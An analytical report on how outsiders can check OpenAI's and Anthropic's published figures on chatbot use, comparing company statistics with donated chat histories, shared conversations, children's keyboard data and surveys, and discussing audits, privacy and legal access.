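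Singapore and Israel do seem to be near the top for both Claude and ChatGPT. Israel, Singapore and Australia had especially high use of Claude per person in August 2025, according to The Decoder's *New data from OpenAI and Anthropic show how people actually use ChatGPT*. OpenAI's data dictionary uses Singapore, the Netherlands, Israel, Switzerland, the United Arab Emirates and Finland as its example countries, and 1 to 6 as its example ranks, so these were probably ChatGPT's top six countries in 2025.

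Countries rank differently by total use. Appel and colleagues report that the United States, India, Japan, the United Kingdom and South Korea have the most Claude.ai conversations. India presumably ranks second largely because of its population. How much each country uses Claude also affects the worldwide mix of topics, since people in countries with low adoption use it mainly for coding. If Claude became more popular in those countries, coding's worldwide share could rise even if nobody changed what they use it for.

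The size of the differences between countries also depends on the measure. In the fitted relationships, a 0.10 increase in exposure goes with a twelvefold increase in Claude use per person, but a rise of only about 20 percentage points in Microsoft's adoption rate. One possible reason is that Microsoft counts someone who opens a chatbot once the same as someone who uses it all day, while Anthropic counts every conversation. Another is that Claude's users may be unusually wealthy. Without a count of Claude's users in each country, we can't separate these explanations.

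OpenAI publishes only countries' ranks, which don't show how large the differences are. In August 2026 it reported that Peru, Uruguay and Costa Rica had risen the most in its ranking, and presented this as part of a closing gap in adoption. But a country can rise in the ranking while falling further behind the leader. Suppose people in three countries send an average of 100, 10 and 9 messages a month, and later send 200, 10 and 11. The third country has moved up to second place, but its gap with the leader has grown from 91 messages to 189.

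## What can outsiders reproduce or inspect?

An outsider could check a published figure, such as the share of ChatGPT messages about work, in four ways. They could recompute it from the tables the company released, or try the company's method on other conversations to see whether it gives sensible results. With more access, they could rerun the method on the company's own conversations. They could also audit the sample by finding out which conversations the company could have drawn and how many it left out.

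These checks catch different mistakes. Recomputing finds arithmetic errors, and rerunning the method elsewhere can expose a badly worded prompt. Only an audit would reveal that a sample was missing a group of people if the company hadn't disclosed the omission.

| Check | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Recompute from released tables | Possible with the Signals files | Possible with the Economic Index files and the results of the 2026 pilot |
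| Run the method on other conversations | Possible with most of the prompts | Possible with published prompts |
| Run the method on the company's conversations | Only OpenAI's research teams | Only Anthropic, which did so for three outside groups |
| Audit the sample | No published outside audit | No published outside audit |

### Recomputing the tables

The first edition of Signals, from February 2026, came as 16 data files with a definition of every column. Readers can test whether the files agree with one another. One file gives each topic's share of messages, another gives the share of each topic's messages that concern work, and a third gives the overall share of work. In any month, they should satisfy

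P(work) = Σ P(topic) × P(work | topic)

where the sum runs over the seven topics. A mismatch larger than rounding and noise could explain would mean that OpenAI had made a mistake in its calculations. A match wouldn't show that the labels were right, because all three files come from the same labelled messages. If the classifier mistook homework for paid work, both sides of the equation would be too high.

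The noise that OpenAI adds for privacy is too small to matter here. OpenAI guarantees differential privacy for each message with ε = 2. A message can count towards at most 21 of the tables, with a weight of at most 1.5, so it can change them by a Euclidean distance of at most √(21 × 1.5²), or about 6.9. OpenAI can add less noise because it samples only 100,000 messages a month, so any particular message is very unlikely to be in the data. At the traffic of June 2025, about 79 billion messages a month, OpenAI's formulas give noise with a standard deviation of two or three messages per count. Sampling error is far larger, at about 95 messages for a topic with 10% of the sample.

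The bigger obstacle is that the files don't combine some variables. None of the February files broke down use by both age and work, for example, so nobody could calculate from them how much of older people's use was for their jobs. Anthropic's Economic Index files, which are on Hugging Face, have the same limitation.

### Running the methods on other conversations

OpenAI and Anthropic have published enough of their prompts for outsiders to apply them to other conversations. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, who ran the four-country study mentioned earlier, applied OpenAI's topic and intent classifiers and Anthropic's work, coursework and personal categories to 202,590 ChatGPT conversations. The two researchers released their labels, prompts and code.

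One group of researchers ran OpenAI's topic classifier on other data. To save money, they gave it only the first five exchanges of each conversation and assigned one topic to the whole conversation, while OpenAI labels single messages. If their percentages differ from OpenAI's, the cause could be a difference in the people studied, the unit of analysis or an error by OpenAI. Running a method on other data can't show which explanation is right. The researchers also point out that using a company's own model to study its product leaves the measurement dependent on that company.

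OpenAI has made its message classifiers unusually easy to check. Chatterji and colleagues used them to label 100,000 WildChat messages and included the labels in the study's replication package. Outsiders can read those messages and judge whether each label is right. Even a category with 0.4% of the labels would supply about 400 examples, many more than the company's own test of 149 conversations could. This check would measure the classifiers' accuracy only on WildChat messages.

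### How Anthropic's 2026 pilot worked

Nobody outside Anthropic or OpenAI can run a classifier on the companies' conversations directly. The closest anyone has come is Anthropic's pilot, in which outside researchers wrote the questions and the company ran them. Anthropic believes this was the first time outsiders had run public, independent studies on an AI company's usage data.

Anthropic chose three groups that it already knew and trusted to handle a trial run: the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and the evaluation group METR. Work began in February 2026, and Anthropic published its account in August.

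Each group submitted a proposal and a set of facets. Anthropic's staff helped put the questions into a form the system could handle, then tested them on WildChat. The groups could revise their questions one last time, and Anthropic's lawyers and privacy team reviewed the final versions. Anthropic then sampled the Claude conversations, ran the system, read every cluster description, and sent the groups the aggregate results. The researchers never saw a conversation with Claude.

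| Group | Subject | Conversations, April and May 2026 | Clusters redacted or removed | Share of conversations in them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | How people and Claude divide work | 249,834 from Claude.ai | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | How people feel while using Claude | About 250,000 from Claude.ai | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | How much time coding agents save | About 250,000 from Claude Code | 1.8% | 2.96% |

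Oxford's percentages leave out the badly phrased facet that Anthropic withdrew completely.

All the conversations came from individual plans. The pilot excluded Team, Enterprise and API customers, and the Claude Code sample included only users who had agreed to let Anthropic train on their data. The restriction to individual plans matters most for METR's question, since many professional programmers presumably use an employer's account. METR's sample usefully covers the weeks before and after the release of a new Claude model, and its early results suggest that newer models save more time.

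The agreements let Anthropic review the research on four grounds: users' privacy, information that could help people break its rules, its own confidential information, and accuracy. They allow the groups to publish findings that embarrass the company. Accuracy is the ground most open to abuse, because a company could call any unwelcome conclusion inaccurate. Anthropic reports that it asked only for corrections to descriptions of its method.

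The redactions can't have changed the large categories much. If 4.28% of conversations are missing, the share of any category can be wrong by at most about four percentage points. But a rare activity could be missing entirely. Anthropic says it released most of the clusters about misuse and held back those that described how people got around its safeguards. The Stanford group instead says the removed conversations were those that didn't comply with Anthropic's usage policies. Anthropic's account is more detailed and probably right, but anyone studying misuse would need to know which is correct.

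Anthropic has put the exact results that the groups received on Hugging Face, so other researchers can check the groups' conclusions or look for patterns they missed.

### What did Stanford find?

Only the Stanford group had finished writing up its study when Anthropic published its account. In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked what work people bring to Claude, how much control they keep, and where things go wrong. Their data cover 25 April to 9 May 2026 and contain 17 facets and 891 clusters.

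The researchers tested each facet on ten WildChat conversations that they had labelled by hand. At first, the model's labels matched theirs 56% of the time. They rewrote the prompts until all the labels on those conversations matched. Even on new conversations, ten correct answers out of ten would be compatible with a true accuracy of only 74%, and the researchers had already used these ten to improve the prompts. The model's accuracy on Claude conversations could therefore be considerably lower than 100%.

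The group then ran the facets on 10,000 more WildChat conversations to see whether the labels were spread over several categories. They measured this with normalised entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log K

where pᵢ is the share of category i and K is the number of categories. H is 0 if every conversation gets the same label and 1 if all the labels are equally common. The facet for how much was at stake in a task scored 0.75. This is a useful way to find a question to which the model always gives the same answer, but it doesn't measure accuracy, since a model that chose labels at random would score close to 1.

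Claude rated the stakes of tasks on four levels. Ephemeral tasks were private and easy to undo, such as personal notes. Operational tasks included a draft presentation for colleagues, and consequential tasks included a delicate email to a client. High-stakes tasks were those where a mistake could have severe consequences, such as a regulatory filing. Shao and colleagues report that 56% of the conversations they could assess were consequential or high-stakes, a finding that Anthropic put first.

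Anthropic's announcement overstates this as "over half of Claude conversations", because the 56% excludes the 34% of conversations that had no task with clear stakes. Consequential and high-stakes tasks make up about 37% of all conversations (56% of 66%). A separate facet supports this reading. If 12% of the assessable conversations were high-stakes, they would be 7.9% of the total, and when Claude identified high-stakes tasks directly, it found them in 7.8% of all conversations.

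The study's text has a similar mistake. It says that Claude actively teaches in 67% of conversations, but that is 67% of the 175,000 conversations that had already passed a screening question about learning. Claude taught in 117,544 conversations, or 47% of the full sample. Outsiders can find both mistakes without access to private data, which is a good argument for publishing the full counts.

The study also shows why it matters who writes the questions. The Economic Index classified 45% of Claude.ai conversations in November 2025 as automation. Shao and colleagues instead used a scale of human control, and found that Claude worked alone or with minimal human input in 18% of conversations, while the human led in 72%. The samples are about five months apart, but most of the gap probably comes from the different definitions. Someone who gives Claude a detailed brief and accepts the first draft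 has delegated the task, but has arguably also led it.

Friction appeared in about half of the conversations. Shao and colleagues define it as anything that slows the user down, from a vague request to an invented fact, so this figure isn't Claude's failure rate. The most common source, in 42% of the cases, was an unclear request combined with a misunderstanding by Claude. Claude tends to report faults when asked to look for them, which may have raised the total.

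Outsiders cannot answer some questions even with all the released results. Shao and colleagues compared 19 countries that each had at least 2,000 conversations, using an index of how ready governments are to use AI. In countries with higher scores, people more often asked Claude to explain its answers (a correlation of 0.54) and less often used them unchanged (−0.46). They suggest that people in less prepared countries may benefit less from AI as a way to learn.

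The difference could also come from the tasks. If people in some countries ask for more translations and fewer explanations of code, they will use more answers unchanged, however keen they are to learn. To test this, researchers would need to compare people in different countries with the same kind of task. They can't do this with the released data, which relate only two facets at a time, such as country and task or country and use of the answer, because the comparison requires all three.

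### What did the pilot leave unchecked?

The pilot is good evidence that outsiders can study Claude conversations without reading them, and the Imperial College audit tested how well the results protect users. Neither was designed to check Anthropic's existing figures. The outside groups chose the questions, but Anthropic drew the samples, ran the system and reviewed the results before anyone else saw them.

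Suppose the company's sampling program accidentally skipped every conversation with more than 50 messages. Stanford's results and the Economic Index would both be missing those conversations, so they could agree perfectly while understating long projects. Even fully independent researchers couldn't detect the mistake by doing another study with the same sampling program.

METR's work comes closest to a replication, since its question overlaps with research by Anthropic's economists on coding agents. Anthropic put the two teams in touch and says both benefited. The contact may well have improved the research, but it also makes agreement between their findings somewhat less independent.

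An outside statistician could audit the sample without anyone reading private messages. The statistician could inspect the sampling program, watch the company draw a new sample, and compare the sample's number of conversations per day, country and plan with the company's totals. The statistician could also record how many conversations each exclusion removes. Auditors do similar work with bank records without publishing any customer's account.

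### Do academic co-authors provide a check at OpenAI?

OpenAI's 2025 ChatGPT study has academics among its seven authors. David Deming of Harvard is the only one without an OpenAI affiliation, and three others list both the company and a university. Harvard's ethics board approved the study.

An ethics board decides whether a study treats people acceptably, for example by protecting their privacy. It doesn't check whether a sample is complete or a classifier is accurate, so its approval isn't evidence that 27% of messages are work-related.

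Co-authors can provide more of a check, because they can ask how the sample was chosen and refuse to sign a paper they don't trust. Deming and the others may have looked closely at the sampling. But the paper describes no independent audit, and none of the researchers saw the messages. They also all have an interest in the paper's success.

*How Organizations Use AI*, the study of company accounts by Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, discloses that David Holtz of Columbia and Prasanna Tambe of the University of Pennsylvania worked on it as paid contractors for OpenAI. The researchers used a random sample of the public companies matched to ChatGPT Enterprise accounts to limit what the study revealed about OpenAI's business, so readers can't tell how many public companies are customers. An outsider could get the financial data from its commercial supplier, but not the customer list needed to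 repeat the analysis.

OpenAI's co-authors seem to have been closer to the data but less independent than the groups in Anthropic's pilot. The pilot groups could publish what they liked, but they knew about the sample only from Anthropic's description. Neither arrangement has produced an account of the sampling by someone with full access and no stake in the result.

### Can regulators or courts force disclosure?

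In Europe, researchers may soon have a legal right to some of OpenAI's data. The Digital Services Act places extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission announced that ChatGPT would count as a very large online search engine (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI had reported about 159.1 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU, according to Search Engine Journal. The company has until January 2027 to comply, so researchers can't use the new right yet.

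According to Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, researchers vetted by the authorities will be able to request data under Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act (DSA) to study "systemic risks", such as harm to minors, elections or mental health, and to judge whether OpenAI's countermeasures work. A study of how often teenagers ask ChatGPT about self-harm might qualify, but a request to recheck the share of messages about programming probably wouldn't.

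It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the law covers, because the Commission designated it as a search engine and most of its uses don't involve searching the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine think one could argue that the chat function is a related system whose risks OpenAI must assess, but they leave the question open. On a narrow reading, researchers could study how ChatGPT selects news sources but not how people use it to talk about a divorce.

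Article 40(12) gives a wider group of researchers access to data that is already public on the service. This is useful for studying social networks, where posts are public, but most ChatGPT conversations are private. The Act also requires a yearly independent audit of whether OpenAI meets its legal duties, but these audits may never check the figures in Signals. None of this applies to Claude, which the August decision doesn't cover.

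American courts have ordered wider access in one case. The New York Times, the Daily News and other news organisations are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. In November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to give them 20 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026. That is about 18 times as many as in the main sample of OpenAI's study. But a protective order limits who may see the conversations, and the newspapers want to find out whether ChatGPT reproduces their articles, not what people use it for.

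In July 2026, the news organisations asked the court to punish OpenAI for deleting conversation logs and concealing tools that could search its training data and ChatGPT's answers for their work, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. OpenAI rejects the accusations and says it was protecting users (24matins, *La guerre du copyright entre la presse américain et OpenAI*, 2026). In early November, the parties were still waiting for a ruling that could decide the case without a trial (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

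Nobody can audit an old sample of conversations if the company has deleted them and kept no record of how it chose them. Privacy rules often require deletion, so a company would have to keep the counts and the sampling program after deleting the text to make later audits possible.

### How much access should outsiders have?

Privacy is the best reason not to release conversations. In a survey of ChatGPT users, *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) found that 47% had used it for advice on health and wellness, 35% for personal finances and 27% for mental health support. Removing names may not be enough to protect users, because someone who mentions a rare illness, a small town and a recent lawsuit could be easy to recognise.

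The same survey found that people's views on sharing chatbot conversations depended mainly on conditions such as user consent and anonymity. This is a reason not to publish a random sample of private conversations, but it supports sharing conversations with the user's agreement.

Companies also have commercial reasons for secrecy. A competitor could use detailed figures to learn which industries are switching products or which customers to approach. A public description of how people defeat a safeguard would also help others defeat it. These concerns are legitimate, but they apply to only part of what outsiders need. A company could publish the share of messages that an exclusion removes without identifying a user, revealing total sales or helping anyone misuse a model. OpenAI already publishes total message counts, which are more sensitive.

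Cost is a harder problem. Anthropic found the pilot slow and expensive because its staff had to review the questions and every cluster of results by hand. It is asking interested researchers to fill in a form while it decides whether it can run more studies. If it can support only a few a year, its choice of partners will determine which questions get answered.

The data clean room that OpenAI used to analyse its users' occupations could be a model for easier access. The company could offer outside researchers a similar arrangement, in which they submit code, an independent committee approves it, and only aggregate results leave the system. Researchers could then change a definition or combine three variables without waiting for the company to do it. They would still depend on the company to include the right conversations in the dataset.

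Data donation lets researchers get chat logs from users, with almost no involvement from the company. ChatGPT lets users download their full history. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella recruited 1,252 people through Clickworker, a site for small paid jobs, and paid them for their histories. Before each upload, a program on the participant's own computer removed names, email addresses and similar details. In a smaller project, *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), 36 American students each contributed a year of conversations for up to $20.

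Donors can also report their age and gender, so researchers don't have to guess these from names. But people who will sell their chat history to a stranger may differ from those who won't, and someone who uses a chatbot mainly to discuss secrets is unlikely to take part. Nor can donors consent for the friends and relatives they write about.

Donated conversations could also help researchers check the companies' classifiers. If donors allowed OpenAI to release the labels it had given their messages, researchers could compare those labels with the text and measure their accuracy on real ChatGPT conversations, which they can't do with WildChat or the published tables. Nobody seems to have tried this comparison yet.

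A shared reporting standard would be less demanding for the companies. They could publish every set of figures with the unit of analysis, the classifier and its measured error rates, and the share of conversations removed at each step. When they changed the classifier, they could label the same sample with both the old and new versions, as Anthropic did in September 2025.

The share removed would be especially useful. If a company excludes a fraction e of all messages and reports a share q for the rest, the true share must lie between

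(1 − e) × q and (1 − e) × q + e

assuming that the labels are right. With a reported work share of 27%, exclusions of 2% would put the true share between 26% and 28%, and readers could forget about them. Exclusions of 20% would widen the range to between 22% and 42%. OpenAI could tell readers which of these is closer to the truth by publishing a single percentage.

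## Do independently collected data agree with the developers' figures?

Researchers can also bypass the companies and collect conversations from users, from public links, or from the keyboards on children's phones. These data support OpenAI's broad picture of what people ask ChatGPT, but not its finding that the share of use that was for work fell sharply. Hardly anyone has collected enough Claude conversations to test Anthropic's figures.

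### What does the AI Observatory add?

The AI Observatory is a public platform led by Anka Reuel of Stanford and Shayne Longpre, a recent MIT PhD graduate. Reuel told Guo, in *We still don't know how people are really using AI*, that "there is no independent source to corroborate" the companies' data. To provide one, the team combined seven existing datasets that other researchers had collected with users' consent. Together they contain 24,521 conversations, or 85,633 exchanges, between about 5,000 people and 52 models, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, from 2023 to 2025.

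The Observatory covers several companies' products at once, which neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's figures do. But it averages only about 470 conversations per model, and it isn't a random sample of any population. Its overall percentages depend on the relative sizes of its seven datasets. Suppose coding makes up 10% of one dataset and 40% of another. Coding would make up 25% of the combined data if the two were equally large, but 16% if the first were four times as large as the second.

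Press reports on the project said that the work filter in Anthropic's Economic Index would drop 48% of conversations. The share a filter removes depends on the conversations it is applied to, so this figure doesn't show that Anthropic discarded half of Claude's traffic before calculating its percentages.

Suppose the filter removes 10% of conversations about work or study and 70% of personal ones (both rates are invented). It would drop 48% of a collection in which 37% of conversations are about work or study, but only 31% on Claude.ai, where Anthropic put work and coursework at 65% of conversations in November 2025. Comparing the dropped conversations with the kept ones wouldn't solve this problem, because both would come from the Observatory's collection, not from Claude's traffic.

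The filter also suited its purpose, since the study was about work. The 48% figure matters less for the editions since January 2026, which report personal use separately.

### Conversation histories from volunteers

Chat histories from people's own accounts are better evidence, because they contain what people typed into the ordinary product, often long before any researcher asked to see it. Several projects have collected these histories from volunteers.

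The company Measure Protocol pays people who choose to share data such as their ChatGPT or Gemini history. Researchers receive the histories without names or other direct identifiers. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (Wang, Bilal and Zaman, 2026) used the histories of 2,626 Americans from July to October 2025, which contained more than 1.1 million prompts.

This kind of recruitment attracted mostly people under 35 to an earlier version of the panel, which had 2,499 Americans and 3,805 Indians. Bilal, Giovagnini and colleagues (2026) compared that version with census data in *From Information to Delegation*. In the American group, 58% were aged 18 to 34, compared with 29% of American adults, and 52% lived in households with incomes under $50,000, compared with 30%. Women made up 58% of the American group. In the Indian group, 77% were men and 89% were under 35. As Bilal and colleagues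 point out, chatbot users are younger than the general population, so part of the age difference may reflect who uses chatbots rather than how the panel was recruited.

*Bowling with ChatGPT* uses InVivoGPT, a dataset that is smaller but covers a much longer period. The researchers recruited 300 ChatGPT users through Prolific, a website for paid studies, and asked them to request their data under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. They paid each participant $5 for donating their conversations and $2 for answering a survey. The dataset contains 138,231 conversations from December 2022 to January 2026.

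Participants needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, so InVivoGPT contains no occasional users. They averaged 461 conversations each, 30% paid for ChatGPT Plus, 61% were men, and half lived in the United States. The researchers promised not to share the conversations and to delete them within three years of finishing the project, which protects the donors but prevents others from checking the labels.

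Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* is by far the largest collection, with 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations from July 2025 to June 2026. They come from 65,689 adults in an opt-in American panel. These adults averaged about one conversation a week, so they seem to be much lighter users than InVivoGPT's.

Health and money are the easiest subjects to compare across the three, because each project reports at least one of them.

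| Source | People | Conversations | Health | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure Protocol, American panel | 2,626 | About 395,000 | 10.5% | 10.9% |
| InVivoGPT | 300 | 138,231 | 10.1% | 9.4% |
| Rutgers panel | 65,689 | 3.4 million | 10.2% | – |

The percentages for Measure Protocol come from dividing the number of conversations on each subject by the total.

The three health figures are close, even though the projects used different classifiers and recruited people with very different habits. All three projects relied on volunteers, so their figures could share a bias. Someone with an embarrassing illness may be less willing to hand over their chat history, which would make all three figures too low.

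The figures also depend on what counts as a health conversation. The 10.2% covers conversations mainly about health. When Rutgers University used a separate classifier to check every conversation for health content, including emotional support, it found some in 22%.

The definition of finance matters just as much. Bilal and colleagues put financial services at 5.1% of American conversations, less than half the 10.9% in the table, although most of the data came from the same panel. They counted a conversation only if it mentioned a specific financial product or service, such as a credit card or an index fund. The 10.9% figure includes any conversation about money, such as how to earn extra money.

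The Measure Protocol studies also count conversations unusually. Because people often change subject within a chat, the researchers split chats of more than ten prompts wherever two consecutive prompts shared no uncommon words. This separates a question about a mortgage from a later one about pasta, and so picks up second topics that Anthropic misses by assigning one topic to each conversation. But it can also split "What would a good mortgage rate be?" from "Should I fix mine for five years?", so a long discussion of one subject may count several times.

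None of this directly contradicts OpenAI's figures. Signals has no separate health category, and most health questions presumably fall under practical guidance, its largest topic. Even if health made up 10% of ChatGPT use and all of it fell under practical guidance, it would be only a little over a third of that topic.

### Do OpenAI's topic shares hold up?

The four-country study by Roy Chowdhury and Garimella is the closest comparison because they labelled donated ChatGPT conversations with OpenAI's own topic prompt. The table compares their results with those of OpenAI's 2025 study, as given in *What ChatGPT Users Want*, and with the latest Signals figures from Southern and from Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*.

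| Topic | OpenAI's study, May 2024 to June 2025 | Signals, September 2026 | Donated histories from four countries, December 2022 to February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 28.3% | 28.1% | 28.8% |
| Seeking information | 21.3% | About 20% | 22.0% |
| Writing | 28.1% | 21% | 21.5% |
| Technical help | – | 4.6% | 8.5% |

The shares for practical guidance and information-seeking agree to within about two percentage points. The share for writing in the donated histories matches Signals but not the 2025 study. The match with Signals is partly a coincidence, because the donated conversations cover more than three years and writing was much more common in the early ones.

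This agreement is good evidence that OpenAI's sampling and calculations contain no major errors, but weaker evidence that the labels are accurate. Both sets of labels come from the same prompt and an OpenAI model, so if the classifier mislabels requests for advice as requests for information, it probably does so in both.

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella also grouped the conversations without using OpenAI's categories, and found patterns that OpenAI's topic shares don't show, however accurate they are. Translation between Urdu and English was the largest group in Pakistan, with 7.2% of conversations. Questions about religion were prominent in Nigeria and Pakistan but not in India or Brazil.

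The donors used ChatGPT for work less than OpenAI's users as a whole did. Work accounted for 20.8% of their conversations and coursework for 19.6%, whereas OpenAI reported that 27% of messages were for work in June 2025. The donors did small paid jobs online and many were students, so few had office jobs that involve writing reports and emails. The classifier's most common mistake was to label personal conversations as work, so the donors' true work share may be even lower.

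These results support OpenAI's claim that most use of ChatGPT's consumer plans is unrelated to work, but not the best-known trend in the company's data, a 20-percentage-point fall in work's share of use in the year to June 2025. Among the donors in India, Nigeria and Pakistan, the split between work and other use has barely changed since mid-2024. The exception is Brazil, where work fell from almost half of conversations in early 2023 to about a fifth.

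One possible reason is that these donors already used ChatGPT so little for work that work's share of their use could not fall by 20 points. Another is that part of OpenAI's trend comes from employees moving their work to company accounts, which its study excludes. Gig workers and students rarely have an employer who buys them ChatGPT Enterprise, so their work would stay in personal accounts and its share of use there would hold steady. The donated data fit both explanations. Histories from a few hundred office workers, including their company accounts, could show which is right.

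According to UNU, 49% of messages in OpenAI's study asked for information or advice and 40% requested a piece of work. Requests for information or advice were also the most common type of message among the donors in every country.

Expressing, OpenAI's category for the rest, is harder to compare. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella compared 449 long-term users' first three active months with their last three, typically 20 months later. The Expressing share rose by 13.7 percentage points, and it rose for 81% of these users. But the classifier often mislabeled other conversations as Expressing.

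One of the researchers read 400 of the conversations classified as Expressing and found that nearly all included a request, although OpenAI defines the category as sharing views or feelings without seeking information or action. For example, one person described a long-distance relationship at length and then asked whether the age gap was acceptable in India. The category's growth among the donors may therefore mean that people say more about themselves when they ask for help, rather than that they increasingly want someone to listen.

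Emotional use seems to be more common than the 1.9% that OpenAI reported for relationships and personal reflection. In the Rutgers panel, 22% of conversations are about health and 20% of those involve emotional support, which is about 4.4% of all conversations. However, the two definitions differ, and the Rutgers figure includes conversations in which support was only one part.

### What do children and teenagers type?

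OpenAI's study excludes people who say they are under 18, and data donation projects usually recruit adults. *How US Youth Use AI Chatbots* (Maheux, Boeldt and colleagues, 2026) instead uses data from Aura, an app that parents install on their children's phones and tablets. Its optional keyboard records what a child types. The study covers 3,363 young Americans who used at least one of 88 chatbot apps between January and September 2025.

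The unit of analysis is the app-day, which is everything one child types into one app on one day. A girl who asks ChatGPT about fractions and later that day role-plays as a vampire on Character.AI adds two app-days. An app-day can have several themes, so the themes' shares add up to more than 100%.

| Theme | Share of 42,355 app-days |
|---|---|
| Using the chatbot as a tool | 62% |
| Violence | 15% |
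| Sexual role-play | 15% |
| General role-play | 9% |
| Romantic role-play | 8% |
| Friend-like conversation | 6% |

These figures don't contradict OpenAI's 0.4% for games and role-play, though they look very different. Maheux and colleagues included apps made for role-play and companionship, where these themes were more common, while children mostly used general-purpose chatbots as tools. The unit of measurement also matters. If a boy sends 40 messages in a day and one describes a sword fight, the whole app-day could be counted as containing violence, though only 2.5% of his messages would be.

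The sample has biases in both directions. Parents who pay for monitoring may be unusually worried about what their child does online, perhaps with good reason. But a teenager who knows about the keyboard can switch it off or borrow a friend's phone. The keyboard doesn't record the chatbot's replies, and the study leaves out chatbots built into other apps, such as Snapchat's.

Some of the ages are clearly wrong. Eight users were listed as one year old, probably because a parent entered the wrong birth date or an older relative was using the device. Six of the nine researchers work for Aura, which sells the monitoring app.

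Still, the study is a good reason not to apply OpenAI's figures to teenagers. Even a modest number of young users could noticeably change a rare category's share of messages. In a hypothetical case where minors sent 10% of all ChatGPT messages and 5% of theirs were role-play, role-play would make up 0.86% of all messages, about twice the share OpenAI reports for adults.

### Conversations that people shared publicly

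Chatbots let users share a conversation through a link. For *SHARECHAT*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) searched for such links in the Internet Archive, which stores copies of web pages. They collected 142,808 conversations from April 2023 to October 2025, of which 102,740 were with ChatGPT and the rest with Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude.

Yan and colleagues sorted users' messages with a classifier that agreed with human labels 82% of the time. On ChatGPT, 34% of the messages were requests for information and about 10% concerned writing. OpenAI's figures for writing have been at least twice as high. The difference may arise because people are more likely to share a surprising answer or a useful explanation than a cover letter they asked ChatGPT to improve.

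People also seem less likely to share conversations containing offensive material. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 2.9% of users' messages in ShareChat and 6.05% in WildChat, whose unusual visitors included many people writing explicit fiction.

ShareChat allows comparisons between products. Seeking information made up 63% of messages on Perplexity, which is built around web search. Claude had the largest share of technical help, at 17%, which fits Anthropic's finding that programmers like it. But that figure comes from only 946 Claude conversations and can't be compared directly with Anthropic's figures for computer and mathematical occupations, which cover more than technical help.

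Yan and colleagues also had a language model judge whether each of a user's aims was met. Claude fully met 88% of them and ChatGPT 83%. Anthropic's classifier rated 67% of Claude.ai conversations as successful. People are more likely to share a conversation that went well, and Claude can meet one aim in a conversation but fail at another, so the gap doesn't mean that Anthropic's classifier is too strict.

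Some people whose chats are in this archive may not have meant to publish them. They may have sent a link to a colleague without expecting a stranger to find it. Obsidian Security's *143,000 Claude, Copilot, ChatGPT Chats Publicly Accessible* (2025) treats a similar collection on the Internet Archive as a leak. Accidental sharing could make the archive more typical of private use, but it also makes the archive's use harder to justify.

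The Washington Post analysed ChatGPT conversations from the same archive. Its notes on method, reposted by aritang, describe a random sample of 500 conversations from 47,000 in English, with a margin of error of 4.36 percentage points. That margin applies only to estimates about the 47,000. It doesn't include the much larger error that could arise because people share only some of their conversations, so it can't be applied to ChatGPT use in general.

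### What can surveys check?

Surveys can reach people who would never donate their chats, including those who don't use chatbots. In a probability survey, everyone in the target population has a known chance of being invited, so researchers can estimate how many people use a product without relying on whoever volunteers. Some people still decline, so researchers weight the responses to adjust for this.

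A Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults in February 2026 found that 49% use chatbots, up from 33% two years earlier, according to TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026). The margin of error would be about 1.4 points for a simple random sample of this size, and weighting makes it somewhat larger. The headline of DeepLearning.AI's *U.S. chatbot use passes 50 percent* (2026) therefore goes slightly beyond the survey's 49%. That article also reports that 44% of adults use ChatGPT and 24% use Gemini.

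These numbers help test Chatterji and colleagues' argument that their data come close to representing the average chatbot user because ChatGPT has so many users. About nine in ten American chatbot users use ChatGPT (44 / 49), so its coverage of people is very good.

But many ChatGPT users also use other chatbots. If everyone who uses ChatGPT or Gemini is among the 49% of adults who use chatbots, at least 19% of adults must use both (44 + 24 − 49), which is almost two fifths of all chatbot users. Someone who plans holidays with ChatGPT and writes reports with Gemini could be in OpenAI's sample, but her conversations about the reports would not be. OpenAI's data may therefore cover less than nine in ten of chatbot users' conversations, even though nine in ten of those users use ChatGPT.

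Web traffic provides another check on how many people use chatbots. OECD's *How people are using GenAI chatbots* counts unique visitors to the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini websites from February 2024 to March 2026. These counts could show whether the companies' claims about growth are plausible in many countries, but they presumably miss people who use only the phone apps, and they don't include what anyone typed.

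A probability survey would also be a good way to test OpenAI's claim that women now slightly outnumber men among ChatGPT's users. The donated histories can't test it, because their share of women depends on who signed up: 34% in the four-country study, 36% in InVivoGPT and 58% in the American Measure Protocol panel. OpenAI's claim covers users worldwide, so an American survey would test only part of it.

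Surveys can also measure people's opinions of AI, which usage counts can't. McClain (2026), in *How opinions and use of AI differ by age*, reports from Pew's data that young adults are the most likely to expect AI to be bad for society and for themselves. OpenAI's finding that users under 26 send almost half of adults' messages therefore doesn't mean that young people are enthusiastic about AI.

### Why do survey answers and message counts differ?

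In Pew's survey, 42% used chatbots to search for information, whereas information-seeking accounts for about 20% of ChatGPT messages. Both figures can be right because the first is a share of people and the second is a share of messages.

InVivoGPT shows the same difference within a single group. When asked what they used ChatGPT for, 45% of participants mentioned medical advice, but health accounted for 10.1% of their conversations. A person who asks about recipes every day and about a rash once a month can truthfully say that she uses ChatGPT for medical advice, though few of her conversations are about health.

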